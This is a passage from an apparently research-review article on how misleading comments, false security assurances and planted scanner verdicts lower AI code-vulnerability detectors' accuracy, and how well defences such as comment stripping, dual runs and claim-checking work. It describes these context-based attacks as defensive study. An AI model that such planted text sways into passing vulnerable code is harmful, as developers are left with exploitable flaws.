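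*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) reports that accompanying text also changed the verdicts of automated reviewers that developers use in practice, although the code stayed the same. Removing the text largely restored detection.

### Whether existing definitions already cover this

These attacks may not need a new category. On a broad definition, an adversarial example is any input that someone has altered to make a model answer wrongly. Context is part of a model's input, so a misleading description qualifies. *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (2026) uses the term this way to describe experiments where altered context raised the average share of vulnerable code from 3.5% to 37.4%.

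Many of these cases also resemble prompt injection, in which an attacker steers a model by putting text into material the model reads. The boundaries of that term are unclear. Thornton describes misleading comments as a form of indirect injection, but also contrasts them with prompt injections because comments are a normal part of code.

The objection is right that nothing in the general idea of an adversarial attack restricts it to the program. A threat model can list context as a point of access, as the table in the first section did for a misleading description. But the formal definitions researchers have used vary *x* and hold *c* fixed, and the defences and tests built on those definitions have the same limitation. A model adversarially trained on renamed variables may deserve to be called robust to renaming, but calling it "robust to adversarial examples" would suggest a protection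 that nobody has tested.

Defences that stop a model from obeying untrusted instructions, like those in the previous section, have a similar gap. The statement that a senior engineer wrote a function isn't an instruction, and it may even be true. An honest contributor could add it to code with an accidental flaw, and the model might then miss the flaw without any attack having taken place. Neither term fits this case, but the developer still ends up with a vulnerability.

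### What a wider threat model would need

A natural extension is to let the attacker change both parts of the input. If Γ(*c*) is the set of contexts that the attacker could supply in place of *c*, the model should satisfy

*f*(*x*′, *c*′) = *f*(*x*, *c*) for every *x*′ in Δ(*x*) and every *c*′ in Γ(*c*).

It is hard to decide what belongs in Γ(*c*). Functional equivalence keeps the right answer the same across Δ(*x*), but there is no comparable rule for context. Suppose the description of the unsafe `read_report` states that the code calling it already rejects names that lead outside the folder. If this is true, an attacker can't exploit the function through that code, but if it is false, the function is dangerous. A model that always ignored the statement would be wrong in one of these cases, so it shouldn't be required to give the same answer in every context.

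The demand makes more sense for text with no bearing on the right answer, such as a mention of delays or security breaches in the request. It is less clear whether an author's identity or an earlier verdict has any bearing. Shahriar and colleagues accept that a junior author or a bad scan result could be a good reason to look more closely. But they argue that a closer look at safe code should find nothing, so it shouldn't raise the number of false alarms, and false alarms did rise.

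That argument is convincing for a model that can find flaws when it examines the code. For a model that can barely tell vulnerable code from safe code, relying on an earlier verdict would be sensible if such verdicts were usually right. In the experiment, the researchers attached the same verdict to vulnerable and safe functions, so it gave no information about which were which. Some of what they measured as bias might therefore be reasonable behaviour where scanners are reliable. Relying on the verdict would still be a risk if an attacker could write it.

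A useful threat model would therefore state who can write each piece of context and which pieces the model may rely on. Tests could then give a model the same program in several contexts and report hits, false alarms and how many individual verdicts changed. These tests would still cover only a sample of possible contexts, because a tester can list the names in a model's vocabulary but not every sentence that someone might write about a function.

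### Separating the code from the text around it

The simplest defence is to give the detector only the code. If the model never receives *c*, its answer can't depend on *c*, however persuasive the text is. Few other defences described so far offer this kind of guarantee. A program can also remove comments reliably, because the language's syntax specifies exactly where they begin and end. Renaming attacks would still work, because the names would remain in the code.

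Removing comments also removes information that might have helped the model. Thornton tested comment removal on four models. Detection rose from 94.0% with the misleading comments present to 96.9% without comments for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 91.9% to 95.9% for GPT-5.2. It fell from 93.0% to 89.0% for DeepSeek and from 92.0% to 91.0% for Perplexity's model.

Thornton advises against removing comments, concluding that it hurts weaker models by taking away useful context. The evidence for this is thin, because DeepSeek also scored 89.0% on code that never had comments, and its improvement to 93.0% with misleading comments was not statistically significant. The evidence that other kinds of text can help is better. When Liu and Gao removed all assurances from their analyser's notes, including the true ones, deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions fell by 10 percentage points.

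A developer could keep the text and run the detector twice, once with it and once without, flagging the code if either run does. Reassuring text then can't cancel a warning from the run without it. Thornton tried this with comments and found 96.1% of the flaws. This method raises more false alarms because it keeps those from both runs, but Thornton didn't measure how many more.

Another option is to check the claims before the model relies on them. Liu and Gao used one request to compare each note with the code and a second to judge the function, with the refuted notes marked as wrong. In a test they specified in advance, deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. A Qwen model improved from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant. The method needs twice as many requests and works only for claims that can be checked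 against the code. For example, the model can't check a claim about what the calling code does unless it also receives that code.

Telling a model to be careful is easier but less dependable. Thornton's instruction to treat comments as untrusted reduced the flaws missed because of comments from 14 to 4. Liu and Gao's best instruction raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the functions they had used to choose it. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which was not statistically significant.

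Thornton's most effective defence was to add a static analyser's findings to the request, which raised detection to 96.9%. But Thornton included only flaws that such tools can detect. On real functions, Liu and Gao found that a full set of true notes improved accuracy by 2 percentage points, within the margin of error. A tool's output is also another text that the model may rely on and an attacker may falsify.

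These defences suit a detector, which can do much of its job from the code alone. But an assistant that writes code depends on comments and descriptions to specify what the code should do, so removing them would remove part of the task.
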